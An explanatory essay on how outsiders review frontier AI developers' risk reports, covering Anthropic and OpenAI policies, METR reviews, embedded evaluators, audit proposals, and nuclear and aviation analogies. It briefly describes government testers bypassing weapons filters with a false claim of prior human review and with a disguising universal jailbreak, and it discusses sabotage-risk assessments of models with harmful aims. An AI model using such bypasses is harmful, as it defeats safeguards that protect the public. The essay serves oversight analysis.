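Outside technical expertise may not change the result if the reviewer lacks access, independence or the power to stop a release. An accountancy firm with full access but no such expertise would confirm the model's score without knowing that the test was out of date. A biologist who could use only the public version of the model might suspect a problem but could not demonstrate it. A consultancy that earned most of its income from the developer might demonstrate the problem but report it only in an appendix. Even if a skilled, independent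 professor with full access proved that the model was dangerous, the developer could still release it.

A right to publish can partly make up for a reviewer's lack of a veto, because a regulator, the board or a large customer may act on the findings. This depends on someone with power reading the findings and believing them.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic sets out in some detail how outsiders review its Risk Reports.

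| Step | What the policy provides | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a review is mandatory | It is if a model passes the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions | Anthropic judges the threshold; the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can find that the report leaves out too much |
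| Choosing reviewers | They need experience of testing for dangerous abilities, reasons to be candid, and no conflicts of interest | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| Giving access | At least one reviewer sees each section, with only legally necessary redactions | Anthropic |
| Commenting | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days | The reviewers, subject to confidentiality |
| Acting on the comments | No required response | The chief executive and the officer |

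As thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not used its right to request a review for the August 2026 report. Without such a request, a model that passed a threshold for biological weapons would not need external review, because the rule that makes review mandatory depends only on automated research.

The reviewers also receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it and any plans for the model. The two executives then share the report with the board and the Trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week of that. If the executives approved a report on 1 June and shared it on 3 June, the reviewers could receive it on 10 June and comment by 10 July, more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment on a draft, but it does not promise to publish their comments. It says it will try to have full reviews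 finished before the board and the Trust see a report, and that it may require this later.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter about personal ties than business ties. Reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or live with anyone who works there. For business ties, Anthropic gives the example of excluding teams whose success depends "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. Read literally, this would admit a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI companies.

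GovAI objects that Anthropic still largely reviews its own work, because independent review happens only under narrow conditions. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. GovAI replies that the company could help create them by committing to work with them, since a new organisation needs to know it will have clients. The yearly third-party review does not solve this problem, because it covers only procedure.

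OpenAI promises less in its Preparedness Framework, which says the Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get" an independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives. The company's compliance document is equally loose. In practice OpenAI has gone further than this requires, letting four outside organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company.

### What reviewers found, and what changed

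Reviewers have had the clearest effect when they could demonstrate a fault. In 2025 Anthropic gave early versions of its filters against weapons questions, along with the filters' internal scores, to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers got past the filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and they found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic reported that it had fixed the first flaw and restructured its safeguards because of the second.

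In the same month, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users online. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish. But a working jailbreak is hard to dispute, and fixing one rarely requires delaying a model's release for months.

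METR has mostly reviewed arguments, which are much easier to dispute. Its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, and agreed.

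The next review, by METR (2026), was more critical. METR examined two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. METR's main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is roughly whether Anthropic's tests would have detected a model with harmful aims. METR raised this disagreement in its reviews of both versions, so the March revision had not settled it.

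METR went further in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for changes Anthropic planned to make, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. Anthropic's policy did not require it to change anything in response.

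Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment section. Claude can read a lot of evidence quickly, but it is hardly an independent judge of its own safety.

METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic is the strongest candidate for a review that affected how a developer applied its framework. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an eleven-week investigation in which METR examined unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without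 AI, though this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

In a comment quoted by thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the study that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A second-hand report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy appeared two weeks later, and the company announced its training delay on 30 November. METR may have sped up both decisions, but Anthropic might have reached them without it. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said the company had asked for the study because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

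METR's other November review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but Anthropic had finished training two more by the time METR published it. A careful review of a risk report can therefore be out of date when it appears, which is one of the better arguments for placing reviewers inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

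METR's team has six members. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require limited redactions, for example of customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees. An unreasonable redaction would therefore probably attract attention.

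UA.News also describes three levels of access, with only METR at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can still publish freely. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The lowest level includes SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, so the specialists best placed to judge a biology test may have the least freedom to criticise it in public.

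Another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help large companies use Claude. This gives it a stronger commercial reason than METR has to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

John Strand, who had said in August that AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves, called Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators the best news he had seen all week. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as objecting that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get much bigger teams with decades of established practice. Employee-level access also gives the evaluators so many documents that six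 people will leave a lot of them unread.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If another team cannot repeat a test, a developer can dismiss an unwelcome result as one team's opinion.

By the start of December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators at work. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had also agreed to independent evaluation in a voluntary White House accord they signed with those two companies in September. METR's November study was separate from the embedded programme and began before it, so it does not show how well embedding works. The programme is not part of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic can end the evaluators' access without amending the policy. In *We Must Pace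 the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company hoped to formalise its new measures over time.

### Proposals for outside audits

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. It sets out options for who should do the review, what evidence to use, how to judge compliance, what to publish, when to review and what should happen afterwards, and combines them into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. A developer could start with the minimalist version and expand it. Such a review would catch a company that skipped a test, but Calder would pass even the comprehensive version because it followed its outdated rule.

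*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks that can give assurance even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. It recommends the lowest level as a starting point for developers generally and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. With these levels, readers would know how much an audit could have missed, which they cannot learn from the phrase "independently reviewed" alone.

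Neither design gives the reviewer power to stop a model. In his November essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks legislators to provide that power. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants compulsory testing and auditing by a government body or government-approved third parties. Under his proposal, the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants the law to require embedded evaluators. These measures would give outsiders much more authority than Anthropic's own policy does.

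All these designs involve showing secrets to outsiders. McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November study by saying that the details were commercially valuable and could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, and a reviewer who sees everything can ease it. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and cannot check either.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, advised on them, and now reviews how the leading developer applies one. It also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with more access and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. With so few qualified organisations, a mistaken assumption at one could affect the whole industry.

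Reviewers also depend on the companies they review. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

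AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with reviewers assigned at random, but there is not yet a pool of competent reviewers to draw from. Even with a fund, reviewers would still depend on the developer for access to carry out the next year's review.

### Nuclear operators and their peers

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate their plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses a company in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

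INPO's evaluators have expertise and access, and their employers have a strong interest in honest results because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. But at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, management changed only after a regulator used its power. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

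Experts and a regulator together can still miss a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid over several years. Neither the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had noticed the damage. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry after INPO's creation, but the Commission also tightened its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

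AI developers would find peer review harder than American electricity companies did in the 1980s. Most of those companies had local monopolies and lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants, while an AI developer would be showing its most valuable work to a direct competitor. Peer review would also have less regulatory power backing it. California's safety law, for example, gives the state no power to shut down a model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

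### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike reviewers of AI safety frameworks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the authority to withhold approval. It could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but much of the expertise needed to judge the aircraft was at Boeing. The FAA cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to approve work on its behalf.

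Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the safety assessment it gave the FAA, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees during flight testing in 2016, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

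An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Some of Boeing's authorised engineers knew more, but their careers depended on the company. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, and restricted what the FAA could delegate before it had checked a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

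The FAA had a reason to delegate the work to Boeing, whose engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone else. Its more specific failure was not reassessing MCAS after Boeing made it more powerful. An AI regulator with a veto could make the same mistake if a developer gave a model new tools after the review without reporting it. Evaluators who work inside the company are more likely to notice such a change than reviewers who receive a finished report, but only if they are still there when it happens.
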